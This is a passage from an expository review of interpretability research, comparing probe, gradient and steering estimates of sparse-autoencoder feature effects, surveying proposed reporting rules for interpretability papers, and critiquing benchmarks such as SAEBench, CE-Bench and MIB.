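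In the last example, the output falls from 1 to 0 on one prompt and stays at 0 on the other, so the average fall is 0.5. The probe predicts this effect exactly, but the attribution is twice as large. A probe can therefore agree with the full intervention without agreeing with the attribution.

### Conditions for agreement

S and E are both zero if the output is linear in the activations, or if steering uses a fixed edit and the activations are normally distributed. In either case, the probe's prediction equals the attribution if and only if O is also zero. Outside these cases, the three terms could still cancel, but there is no general reason to expect them to.

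Real SAE features seem far from meeting these conditions. Most are inactive on most text, so their activations are far from normally distributed. Their scores are also strongly correlated with other directions. Guo and colleagues estimated a variance inflation factor for the features they selected, which is 1 if a score is uncorrelated with all other directions. The medians for the four models were between 78 and 142, so the other directions together predict about 99% of the variance in a typical score.

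For some uses, the probe only needs to rank the features correctly. If every probe prediction were 30 times too large, the ranking would still be perfect, and Kendall's tau with the attribution would be 1. The rankings differ only when the errors vary enough between features to change their order. The theorem gives the size of each feature's error but not how often the order changes, which has to be measured experimentally.

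### Tests on four language models

Guo and colleagues ran their experiments on GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with one SAE at one layer of each. The eleven tasks covered factual recall (such as capitals and occupations), antonyms, last letters of words, indirect object identification, completing a pattern from examples, and arithmetic. They used 7,063 prompts to select features and 1,755 others to test them. Most of the selected features came from FDFI, which uses natural prompts to estimate each feature's importance for predicting the output, while allowing for correlations among features.

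The attribution of a steering edit was typically only 2.8% to 4.6% of the probe's prediction. The medians for S and O were 58% to 92% and 41% to 59% of the prediction, respectively. Noisy slopes are unlikely to explain the gap between attribution and prediction. When probes were simulated with true slopes equal to the attributions, the median ratio was higher than the observed one in all 20,000 simulations for each model.

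Noise accounts for much of the disagreement about signs. The slope and the attribution had opposite signs for 22% to 36% of features, less than the 39% to 45% in the simulations. Of the 141 cases where both differed significantly from zero, 27 had opposite signs, so the slope had the right sign about four times in five, even though its size was far off.

The researchers then removed one feature at a time and compared the actual change in the output with two predictions. The gradient prediction used each prompt's own gradient, and the probe's used the feature's direction at the final token:

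| Model | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe | Correlation with actual effect, gradient | Correlation with actual effect, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

Gradients clearly did better than the probes, but the probes' sign accuracy of 17% to 35% exaggerates the difference. A prediction of zero counts as an error, and the probes predict zero whenever the feature is inactive at the final token. These errors, rather than systematically wrong signs, bring the accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing. Ablation can still change the output in these cases because it removes the feature at every token except the first, including tokens that the probes don't use.

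A breakdown by feature separates these zeros from wrong signs. Across the four models, the probe prediction and the attribution were both non-negligible for 331 feature–task pairs, and their signs matched in 217 (66%). This compares averages over prompts with the attribution, so it can't directly replace the percentages in the table, but it suggests that the probes contained some information about direction.

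Averaging over all the prompt's tokens largely removes the zeros caused by unread tokens. Probes on averaged scores ignored the edit for at most 2% of features, compared with 9% to 53% for probes on the final token. But the probes on averaged scores still overstated the effect. The typical attribution was only 6% to 30% of their prediction, and their signs were wrong for 16% to 54% of features.

Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that FDFI ranks first of 39 raises this to 0.353. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raises it to 0.403, although that edit is only a quarter as large. The gradient predicted both changes closely. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the overall results. Their selection rule required the gradient method to do better than FDFI on the task, and only this task qualified.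 The example illustrates how a ranking can mislead, but it can't show how often that happens.

### How small an edit has to be

At very small steering strengths, the attribution matched the measured effect almost exactly. The signs agreed for all 380 features in one test, and the typical ratio between the two values was between 1.000 and 1.001. This agreement is mainly a check of the calculation, because a gradient is by definition the effect of a tiny change. These small edits typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1% of its value.

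Steering strong enough to be useful is a harder test. Guo and colleagues added each feature's direction at one and at five times its largest recorded activation:

| Added strength | Runs in which the answer's first token changed | Features whose effect differed from the attribution by more than half |
|---|---|---|
| One maximum activation | 5% to 22% | 4% to 24% |
| Five maximum activations | 30% to 68% | 65% to 74% |

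The ranges cover the four models. The attribution was therefore least accurate for the edits that most often changed the answer. At the higher strength, it was still more accurate than the probe's slope for at least 95% of features, but a researcher who wants to know the effect of strong steering has to measure it.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, explain how the error grows. For an edit δ, it is

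actual effect − gradient estimate = ½ δ · Cδ + smaller terms

where C contains the output's second derivatives, which measure how quickly the gradient itself changes. Doubling a small edit doubles the estimate but roughly quadruples the error. In the x²/4 example, removing an activation of 2 gives an estimate of −2 and an actual effect of −1. Removing only half of it gives −1 and −0.75, so the error falls from half of the estimate to a quarter.

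Zhang and Wang tested gradient estimates of the effects of components such as attention heads, which move information between tokens. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the average error on the five most important components was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. In one case, the head with the seventh-largest true effect ranked 27th by gradient estimate.

The correction adds the ½ δ · Cδ term, whose size relative to the estimate is used to flag unreliable components. It reduced the error in 13 of the 14 combinations. In the other, the error rose from 22% to 47%, but fell to 18% when the correction was applied in five smaller steps. Errors on factual recall stayed high, at 36% to 66% after the one-step correction. So gradients are a good way to find candidates, but they can't guarantee that the candidate with the largest estimated effect has the largest actual effect.

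Removing several features together also makes a larger edit. On the prompt "Italy's most widely spoken language is", Guo and colleagues removed two different sets of ten features, one set at a time. The sum of the individual gradient estimates predicted that the probability of "Italian" would rise for both sets, but it fell both times.

### Written descriptions have the same limit

Guo and colleagues studied correlations, statistical tests and probes, all of which use the model's activations and its output. Detection, fuzzing and simulation don't use the output. Models A and B from the first example have the same activations on every prompt. A description of x₁ would therefore get the same score in both, apart from randomness in the explainer and the judge, even though removing x₁ affects only one of them.

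These scores carry less information about a feature's effect than correlations between its activations and the model's output. Suppose someone replaced the weights in every layer after the SAE with random ones. The feature would still activate on the same text, and its description would keep its detection score, but steering the feature would have a very different effect. Correlations with the output would at least show that the outputs had changed.

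This argument applies to any score computed only from natural text and activations, however good the judge is. A language model can write new test passages to widen the range of inputs, but the model under study still processes ordinary text without an intervention. The argument does not apply to vocabulary projection, which uses the model's output weights, or to token change, which uses an intervention, because both add information that activations lack.

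Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, reach a similar conclusion by classifying kinds of evidence. They treat an automatically written description of a feature as evidence of an association, which doesn't confirm the feature's causal role however well the description predicts activations. An ablation supports the stronger claim that a particular edit changes the output on the tested prompts, but it doesn't show that the component is the only mechanism or that the result holds elsewhere. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how often evidence of an association misleads.

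A few interventions can remove some of the ambiguity. In the two-activation example, changing x₁ once is enough to distinguish A from B. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar case in circuit discovery, where several explanations fit the natural data but editing single components leaves only one.

### Agreement in practice

The proposition shows that in some possible model, activation patterns do not determine the effect of an intervention. Trained language models might rarely resemble that model. The tau of 0.298 between interpretability and steering across whole SAEs is compatible with the proposition, but a much higher value would be too.

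Guo and colleagues used six methods to choose sets of up to ten features, then removed each set on held-out prompts and measured the average change in the output. Sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, rank test or probe slope in all 28 combinations of model and task. FDFI, which uses only natural data, did better on average than the other observational methods. On Gemma 2 2B, its sets had an average effect of 0.72, compared with 0.51 for gradient selection. Gradient selection had the larger effect on the other three models, but the overall difference between the two methods was not statistically clear once the analysis allowed for variation between tasks.

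The setup of the comparison also favours the gradient method. This method picks the features whose estimated effects add up to the largest total, so its features mostly push the output in the same direction. The other methods ignore direction, so their features can push in opposite directions and partly cancel. The test would be fairer if every method chose features whose effects have the same sign.

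Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared causal effects in the instruction-following version of Gemma 2 9B with a probe that other researchers had designed to detect whether a statement is true. They told the model to answer true-or-false factual questions incorrectly. They then ranked SAE features by how closely their directions matched the probe's, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 22 (11%) of the top 200 features in each ranking were the same, though chance would give about 2.4.

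They then removed equally large sets of features and counted how often the answer changed. In the main experiment, removing features that ranked high in both rankings changed 13% to 27% of answers, depending on the size of the set. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. When they ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the results were 12.2% for both rankings, 8.5% for the probe only and 1.0% for random features. Features that closely matched the probe therefore had a larger effect than random ones, even when they did not rank high in the gradient ranking.

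Neither ranking accounted for how active each feature is, although ablation can only remove activity that is present. When Tiwari and colleagues selected 16 features by combining each feature's match with the probe and its activation, ablating them changed 17.6% of answers. Ablating the 16 features that best matched the probe changed 6.1%, and ablating 16 features from both rankings changed 13%. The combined selection used no gradients of the model's output and no interventions. How well researchers can identify influential features from natural data therefore depends heavily on the statistic they use, and the low overlap between these two rankings may understate how well it can be done.

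## Reporting rules proposed for interpretability papers

Many disagreements between studies come from details that papers often leave out, such as which passages the explainer saw or how the researchers averaged a steering score. Five recent proposals would have authors report more of these details or state their claims more precisely. They would make single papers easier to judge but would help less with combining results, because an author could follow all five without naming the judge model or publishing the scores of individual features.

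### Details needed to repeat a score

van der Ben and colleagues propose a Minimum Reporting Checklist for explanation-based scores. It has five fields:

| Field | What the author reports |
|---|---|
| Corpus | Name, size and kind of text |
| Sampling | Number of activating passages and how the author chose them (for example, the top ten from a pool of 100) |
| Draws | Number of independent draws, with a single draw listed as a limitation |
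| Explainer | Model name and version |
| Stability | The ICC, the top-k lift or both |

The checklist's fields come from the factors that van der Ben and colleagues varied in their experiments. They never changed the judge, so the checklist has no field for it. Two judges differed by 0.05 on average in the Neuronpedia scores that Chen recomputed, which supports adding one. The checklist also omits the prompts, the layer, the choice of features and the formula for the score.

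Identical entries don't guarantee comparable scores. The four Apertus runs with nominally the same set-up would have the same entries for corpus, sampling and explainer, yet one had a detection average about 0.08 below the others.

Gipiškis and Kurasova, in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, propose a form that describes the metric instead of the study. XAI, or explainable AI, is the wider field that includes explanations of single decisions, such as which parts of an image led a classifier to its answer. In eleven surveys of XAI metrics, they found that papers use the same name for different computations, and many don't say which property a new metric is supposed to measure.

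Their card has 12 fields, including the metric's target property, its assumptions, the evidence for its validity and its known failures. Two other fields would be especially useful for interpretability scores. Under "gaming risk", the author explains how a method could get a high score without being any better. For detection AUC, the author could write that an overly broad description can score almost 1. Under "disagreement handling", the author says which property takes priority when two metrics conflict, as detection and steering often do.

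The example card shows that the template needs a field for a metric's formula and whether higher scores are better. The card describes Deletion AUC. To compute it, researchers remove the parts of an input that an explanation ranks highest and plot the model's confidence as it falls. The score is usually the area under this curve, so a good explanation gets a low score, but the card gives a high score to a fast fall in confidence. Without the formula, a reader can't tell which version the card describes.

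The card is also meant only for papers that introduce a metric. A paper that uses detection to compare SAEs wouldn't need one, so the card can't replace the checklist.

### Assumptions behind a causal claim

Identification assumptions are the conditions under which the evidence leaves only one possible answer to a causal question. In the earlier example of two models with identical data, natural prompts alone couldn't determine the effect of removing x₁, so a researcher who claimed to know it from those prompts would need a further assumption about how the model works.

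Econometricians routinely state such assumptions. In *Position*, Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to do the same, with five requirements:

1. Say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or reports an association.
2. If the claim is causal, name the identification strategy in the abstract.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence for each.
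4. For each core assumption, provide a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail.

They argue that the results researchers usually report don't test these assumptions:

| Method | Usual evidence | Assumption it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Patching changes the output | The circuit is complete, and patching doesn't activate a parallel pathway |
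| SAE steering | Amplifying a feature changes behaviour | The SAE has found the model's own basic units, not one of many possible decompositions |
| Probing with ablation | Size of the ablation effect | The concept is stored in one place, and ablation removes all of it |
| Causal abstraction (matching activations to the variables of a simpler causal model) | Alignment score | The search found a real match, not an artefact |

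In two of the examples in *Position*, such assumptions failed after publication. In one, researchers patched a direction that seemed to carry a known feature and got the expected change in behaviour, but activating a direction at right angles to it had the same effect. In the other, about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data, which is evidence against the idea that SAEs find a single correct set of features. A list of assumptions in the earlier papers would have made clear which of their conclusions depended on the one that failed, though it wouldn't have prevented either problem.

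*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets standards for claims rather than providing a reporting form. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning that a targeted test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, which in this paper includes holding on inputs unlike the original data as well as across runs. It should also predict what will happen under untested conditions.

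Their main example is a neuron that makes a model translating into Spanish choose the masculine "el" for "the doctor". If every doctor in the data is male and every man is a doctor, the neuron could represent either the profession or the gender. Both interpretations fit all the data, but only the first means the model infers gender from profession. To meet the standards, an author would have to choose one interpretation and predict the neuron's activation on sentences about female doctors or men in other jobs. An author can meet Lin and Liu's fourth requirement by naming a finding that would count against an assumption, so meeting it doesn't necessarily lead to a new prediction.

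Lee and colleagues also rate four families of methods, and none meets all three standards. They rate SAEs "maybe" on falsifiability and prediction and "no" on reproducibility. The paper gives no rule for assigning these ratings, so they are best treated as opinion. The standards apply more naturally to claims than to methods, since SAE papers can differ in whether they make a precise prediction.

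### How often papers state their assumptions

In Lin and Liu's first audit of published papers, one coder searched the main text of ten papers on circuits, SAEs, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some. Five papers offered a result such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions, which Lin and Liu call validation-metric substitution. Three more did this in part, and the two that avoided it were mainly critiques of existing methods.

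A second audit covered 30 papers, with two coders working independently. No paper had a dedicated section on assumptions. The number that substituted a metric was 19 if disagreements between the coders went to the more lenient verdict and 26 if they went to the harsher one. Agreement between the coders was as follows:

| Question | Same verdict | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of claim does the abstract make? | 80% | 0.56 |
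| Does the paper state its assumptions? | 57% | 0.26 |
| Does it include a test that could refute the claim? | 77% | 0.52 |
| Does it substitute a metric for assumptions? | 77% | 0.43 |

Cohen's kappa is 0 if two coders agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. The value of 0.26 implies that the coders would have agreed on about 42% of papers by chance, so their actual agreement of 57% is a small improvement. Lin and Liu say that the coders disagreed about whether informal remarks on limitations count as partial disclosure.

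The bigger problem is that the coders saw only the title, abstract, research area, venue and year. An abstract can't contain a section on assumptions, so a count of 0 out of 30 was almost guaranteed. Lin and Liu still call it their robust finding and cite a further check of 20 papers, which also used only abstracts. The real evidence is the first audit, which found no such section in any of its 10 papers. Even if those papers had been a random sample, that result would be compatible with up to 26% of papers having one. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so the range could be wider.

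The substitution count has the same weakness. An author who mentions faithfulness in the abstract and discusses its assumptions on page four could be counted as substituting one for the other. Another coder's verdicts on the 30 records agreed poorly with the earlier lenient ones, with a kappa of 0.25 on substitution and 0.08 on assumptions.

The audits therefore make it plausible that few papers list their assumptions, but they don't show how few. Lin and Liu say their argument doesn't depend on the counts, which is fair, because a causal claim needs assumptions regardless of how many papers list them.

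### Measuring five dimensions

The rules so far mostly concern what authors write about results they already have. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also recommend what to measure:

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do importance scores match the effects of interventions? | Correlation between the two |
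| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified components explain? | Share of prompts on which intervening has at least a minimum effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive new seeds, settings and paraphrases? | Similarity of the features found with different seeds |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Performance lost without them, and performance kept with only them |
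| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Accuracy of people's predictions with the explanation minus accuracy without it |

Under the proposed protocol, an author first specifies the model, the layer, the behaviour and what counts as success. The author then chooses baselines such as random directions, runs the method with several seeds and settings, and measures all five dimensions. The paper must report the results for every dimension, including unfavourable ones, and any behaviour that the method fails to explain.

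This would make selective reporting harder. The first dimension would also produce more evidence of the kind Guo and colleagues collected by comparing predictions with actual ablations. But the framework includes almost no explanation-based scoring. None of its measures tests how well a description predicts a feature's activations, and the fifth dimension relies mainly on people instead of a judge model.

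Some of the formulas would also make careful papers look worse. Specificity is

|effect on the target behaviour| / sum of |effects| on the target and all control behaviours

Suppose a component has an effect of 1.0 on the target and 0.1 on every control. Its specificity is 1 / 1.4 = 0.71 with four controls but 1 / 3 = 0.33 with 20. The measure of sensitivity to settings has a similar flaw, because it divides the gap between the best and worst results by the average, and trying more settings can widen that gap but never narrow it. Scores from different papers can therefore be compared only if the papers use the same controls and settings. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas aren't the only correct ones.

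### What the proposals leave out

"Partly" in this table means that the proposal covers a related item or only some of the information:

| Item | Checklist | Disclosure requirements | Evaluation card | Five dimensions | Three standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and passages | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Explainer model | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Judge model | No | No | No | No | No |
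| Layer | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Stability | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Causal assumptions | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Finding that would refute the claim | No | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Comparison with baselines | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Ways to inflate the score | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Scores of individual features | No | No | No | No | No |

The last row matters most for comparing causal and explanation-based scores. The example of two SAEs with three features each showed that the averages can agree perfectly while the two scores move in opposite directions from feature to feature. A later author who has only the averages can't detect this. The evaluation card has a field for a link to the code, but code alone isn't enough if rerunning it takes weeks or the judge model is no longer available.

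### The 90-SAE study as a test case

The study by Wang and colleagues is a good test of the rules because it is the largest direct comparison of interpretability and steering, and anyone summarising the field would want to combine it with others. Here are the checklist and Lin and Liu's requirements, filled in from the main text and Appendices A to D:

| Item | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | The SAEs learned from the Common Pile, with about 500 million tokens each. No name for the text behind the interpretability scores | Partly |
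| Sampling | For the description, the ten strongest passages and five weaker ones. For the score, two more of each kind and ten random passages | Complete |
| Draws | One set of passages per feature, not listed as a limitation | Partly |
| Explainer | One language model writes and judges the descriptions. No name | Missing |
| Stability | No ICC or top-k lift | Missing |
| Type of claim | An association between interpretability and steering, and a causal claim that their selection method improves steering | Partly |
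| Identification strategy | Steering on held-out instructions, but not named as such in the abstract | Partly |
| Numbered assumptions | None | Missing |
| Tests of assumptions | Kendall's tau within groups that share an architecture, a sparsity level or a language model | Partly |
| Effect of failed assumptions | They suspect that features with little steering effect distort the first result, and do a second analysis after selection | Partly |

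Wang and colleagues do name GPT-4o-mini as the judge for steering, describe the passages in detail and say that they released their code, configuration files and logs. Some of the missing entries may be in those files.

Wang and colleagues say that their groups vary in one respect and match in the others, which would control for confounding. Writing this down in a numbered assumptions section and checking it would have exposed a problem with the grouped results. The BatchTopK group contains 18 SAEs from six sparsity levels and three language models, so two factors vary at once. The groups for sparsity and language model have the same problem.

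The missing details that would stop a later author from using the results depend on what that author wants to combine. For example, somebody who trains ten new SAEs and wants to add them to the original 90 would have to score their interpretability with the same text, explainer and judge. If the original paper doesn't name these, a difference in scores between the old and new SAEs could be due to a difference in procedure.

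The score's definition causes another difficulty. Wang and colleagues call it "average precision" in the main text, but their formula gives the share of correct verdicts, which can't be converted into the AUC that other studies report. For example, if a feature has four active and ten inactive test passages and a judge gets 12 of the 14 right, the score is 0.86. The AUC is (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75 if the judge missed two active passages, but (1 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.90 if it wrongly accepted two inactive ones. To calculate the AUC, a later author would need the number of errors of each kind, which neither the checklist nor the disclosure requirements include.

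Studies don't need matching scores if only their correlations are combined, because each study ranks its own SAEs. The main obstacle is then the missing stability figures. For example, with the reliabilities of 0.7 assumed earlier, the measured tau of 0.298 would reflect a true value of about 0.45. Another study with almost noise-free scores might measure 0.45 directly. The two studies would agree on the true value, but their results would appear to differ, and a simple average would give 0.37.

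Wang and colleagues could estimate these reliabilities without new experiments. Each SAE has 100 scored features, so they could split the features randomly into two halves, average the scores in each half and correlate the two averages across SAEs. A correlation of 0.54 between the halves would imply a reliability of 2 × 0.54 / 1.54 = 0.70 for the full set. This method would measure the noise from the choice of features, but not any error that affects all features alike, such as a lenient judge. Anyone could do the same calculation if the individual feature scores were public.

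The missing list of assumptions affects what the average of the taus means, though not whether it can be computed. A tau within truly matched groups measures something different from a tau across different models and sparsity levels.

### Objections to the rules

Some researchers see interpretability as engineering and aim for a tool that works rather than a proven causal explanation. Lin and Liu reply that their requirements apply only to papers that use causal language. This reply is inadequate because an author could replace "causes" with "is associated with" and still recommend a feature for steering, which makes sense only if the feature has a causal effect.

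But the objection holds for narrower claims. If amplifying a feature makes a model write about war on new prompts, a researcher can use it to steer the model that way whether or not the SAE found the model's basic units. Authors should have to defend only the assumptions their conclusions depend on, and a standard list for each method could easily include others.

Another objection is that the field is too young for fixed standards. Lin and Liu answer that they don't impose a particular causal framework and only want authors to state what their interventions already assume. This answer is convincing for disclosure rules, since naming a judge or an assumption doesn't commit anyone to a theory, but less convincing for rules that prescribe a formula or a pass mark. The specificity measure could become standard before researchers agree on a set of control behaviours, and Barez and colleagues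 accept that thresholds may be arbitrary.

Barez and colleagues also warn that measuring all five dimensions may be too expensive for large studies, especially with human participants. Based on the running times Wang and colleagues report, repeating the interpretability scores for all 90 SAEs would take about 15 hours on their two GPUs, while repeating the steering scores would take about 1,620 hours, or more than two months. It is therefore reasonable to expect repeated draws for explanation-based scores, but for steering, splitting the existing features may be the best most groups can do.

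Authors can also fill in forms without much thought. Lin and Liu want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions and tests from standard phrases, but they also supply templates for each method, which authors can copy, and this makes standard phrases more likely. The audit suggests that reviewers would struggle to spot them, since two coders using the same written rules agreed on only 57% of papers when judging whether the authors had stated their assumptions. Lin and Liu take this as a reason for a dedicated section. Such a section would be easier to find, but reviewers would still have to decide whether its contents were meaningful.

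Gipiškis and Kurasova partly address this by separating two kinds of fields. A language model could draft factual entries, such as the metric's name and the link to the code, while authors would write the entries that need judgement, such as gaming risk. Authors who mark a field as not applicable have to say why. Factual entries are also the hardest to fill with empty phrases, because it is easy to check whether a paper names the judge and its version.

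## Common benchmarks, evaluation records and whether reporting rules change practice

Under the rules described so far, authors disclose their procedure. Researchers can also agree to run the same metrics on the same models and data. For explainable AI in general, *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) found 362 publications on evaluation metrics but no standard protocol. In interpretability, researchers in 2026 were using shared benchmarks such as SAEBench, which scores SAEs, and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which compares methods for locating circuits and concepts. These benchmarks make results comparable, but the leading method changes with the metric, and some of SAEBench's metrics are too unreliable for choosing an SAE.

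### What SAEBench fixes

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B or Pythia-160M. All of them learned from the same data in the same order. The benchmark then computes eight metrics, which takes about 110 minutes per SAE on one consumer graphics card. With 40 to 200 active features per token, the leaders on Gemma were:

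| Metric | What it measures | Leading type |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text from the SAE's reconstruction | BatchTopK, below 100 active features |
| Automated interpretability | Share of passages that a judge labels correctly from a description | None named |
| Sparse probing | Accuracy of a classifier that sees only a few features | Matryoshka |
| Absorption | How often specific features replace a general one | Matryoshka |
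| RAVEL | Whether swapping features changes one fact and preserves another | Matryoshka |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few features rids a classifier of a bias | Matryoshka |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing one class's features harms only that class's classifier | Matryoshka |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes hazardous biology knowledge and little else | None named |

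A benchmark with a fixed procedure can supply many of the details that papers often omit. For automated interpretability, SAEBench specifies the text (the Pile), the judge (GPT-4o-mini) and 14 test passages per feature, four from activating text and ten random. Wang and colleagues used the same mix of passages in their study of 90 SAEs but didn't name the text or the judge. An author who runs SAEBench unchanged discloses both by naming the benchmark and its version.

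The benchmark also preserves any flaws in the procedure. Ten of the 14 passages are inactive, so always answering "no" scores 0.71. A score of 0.84 is therefore less than halfway from that baseline to a perfect score.

SAEBench gives the same SAEs both an explanation-based score and a causal score from RAVEL, the editing test that Korznikov and colleagues used. Karvonen and colleagues found that fewer active features often help interpretability, while more active features improve RAVEL scores, so the two scores tend to rank different SAEs highest when sparsity varies. They suggest 50 to 150 active features as a compromise and advise against combining the metrics into one score, since any choice of weights would be arbitrary.

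### Comparable numbers from unreliable metrics

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits six of SAEBench's evaluations. Chanin co-authored SAEBench and calls it the de facto standard. Since SAEBench was published, its maintainers have added sae-probes, a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five.

Running SAEBench twice with the same random seed hides the noise that comes from the seed. Chanin scored one SAE with five seeds and calculated how far apart two SAEs must be, with one run each, before the difference is reliable:

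| Metric | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, five features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 features removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The low noise in automated interpretability is as expected, since SAEBench averages the scores of 1,000 features.

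To test validity, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with known features and compared each metric with how closely the SAE's directions matched the true ones. Sparse probing had rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87, excluding features that the SAEs weren't expected to learn. TPP had a correlation of −0.03 with ten features removed. SCR had a correlation of 0.65 with ten removed, but −0.31 with 50 and −0.64 with 500. Even with ten removed, a perfect SAE built from the true features had a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

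Chanin recommends avoiding both TPP and SCR. The case against TPP is strong. SCR with ten features removed did about as well as some versions of sparse probing, but it is hard to trust because its sign changes with an arbitrary setting. Without these two metrics, Matryoshka SAEs have a narrower advantage than the original results suggest, but they still lead on sparse probing, absorption and RAVEL. Like other tests on artificial activations, this one had to leave out automated interpretability.

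Metrics also agree less when the SAEs are similar. The average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44 across four deliberately different SAEs, but 0.08 across four variants of Matryoshka. Both estimates are rough because each uses only four SAEs, but the Matryoshka comparison is closer to what designers do when they adjust one setting. In that comparison, only seven of 34 versions of the metrics clearly distinguished differences between the variants from training noise, and four of those seven measure reconstruction.

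### A benchmark tuned to agree

Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, propose a cheaper interpretability score that needs no judge model. They used 5,000 pairs of contrasting stories, with both stories in a pair about the same subject. For each pair, C is the largest difference between the two stories in any feature's average activation, and I is the largest departure of any feature from its average over all pairs. Both use rescaled activations. The final score is

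C + I − αS

where S is a sparsity term that presumably rises with the number of active features. Gulko and colleagues tried several values of α on 48 SAEs with known SAEBench interpretability scores and kept the value that agreed best:

| Score | Pairs in the same order as SAEBench | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| C + I | 70.1% | 0.55 |
| C + I − S | 75.5% | 0.68 |
| C + I − 0.25S | 77.3% | 0.71 |

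The 0.71 correlation comes from the same 48 SAEs used to choose α, so it isn't an independent test. The other 45 SAEs in the study had no public SAEBench scores. However, tuning one number on 48 SAEs can't inflate the correlation much, and adding the penalty without tuning already raised it to 0.68.

The penalty is a bigger problem because SAEBench's interpretability score often falls as more features become active, so subtracting S can bring the two benchmarks closer regardless of what the stories measure. Even if C + I were pure noise, the penalised score would still tend to rank sparse SAEs above dense ones, as SAEBench does. A fairer test would compare SAEs of equal sparsity, or report how well S alone predicts the SAEBench score.

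The untuned correlation of 0.55 is better evidence that the stories measure something related to SAEBench's score, although C and I may also vary with sparsity. The SAEBench scores, which Gulko and colleagues call "ground truth", are themselves a judge model's verdicts on 14 passages per feature, so agreement with them can't show that either benchmark is valid.

### How MIB ranks circuit methods

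For circuits, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) pairs every prompt with a fixed second prompt that supplies the replacement activations. The tasks are indirect object identification (IOI), arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions, in up to four language models. Researchers can develop methods on public data, but the leaderboard uses a private test set.

Each method ranks a model's connections by importance. MIB then measures faithfulness f for circuits of ten sizes k, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and summarises the results in two ways:

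CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, so higher is better. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better. CPR is suited to finding components that help with the task, while CMD is suited to finding a circuit that reproduces everything the model does, including its mistakes.

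Mueller and colleagues found that the search method EAP-IG did best overall on both. These are some of the CMD results, together with a test on a small model with a known circuit:

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen | Known circuit (AUC, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| EAP, average activations | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
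| EAP, second prompt | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, second prompt | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

EAP does better on CMD with activations from the second prompt than with averages, partly because the test also replaces activations with those from the second prompt. On the known circuit, EAP does better with averages. Five other methods or variants recovered that circuit better than this version of EAP-IG. One small model is too little evidence to overturn the ranking, but the most faithful circuits evidently don't have to be the most accurate.

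The poor results for exact patching are surprising because it measures every effect directly. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it used too few prompts, or that effects measured one at a time don't predict the effect of removing many connections together. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, give an example of the second problem in GPT-2's IOI circuit, where backup components take over when the main ones fail. Patching the main group had an effect of 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups. When they stopped downstream components from compensating, the effect rose to 1.16 for the main group and fell to 0.60 for the backups.

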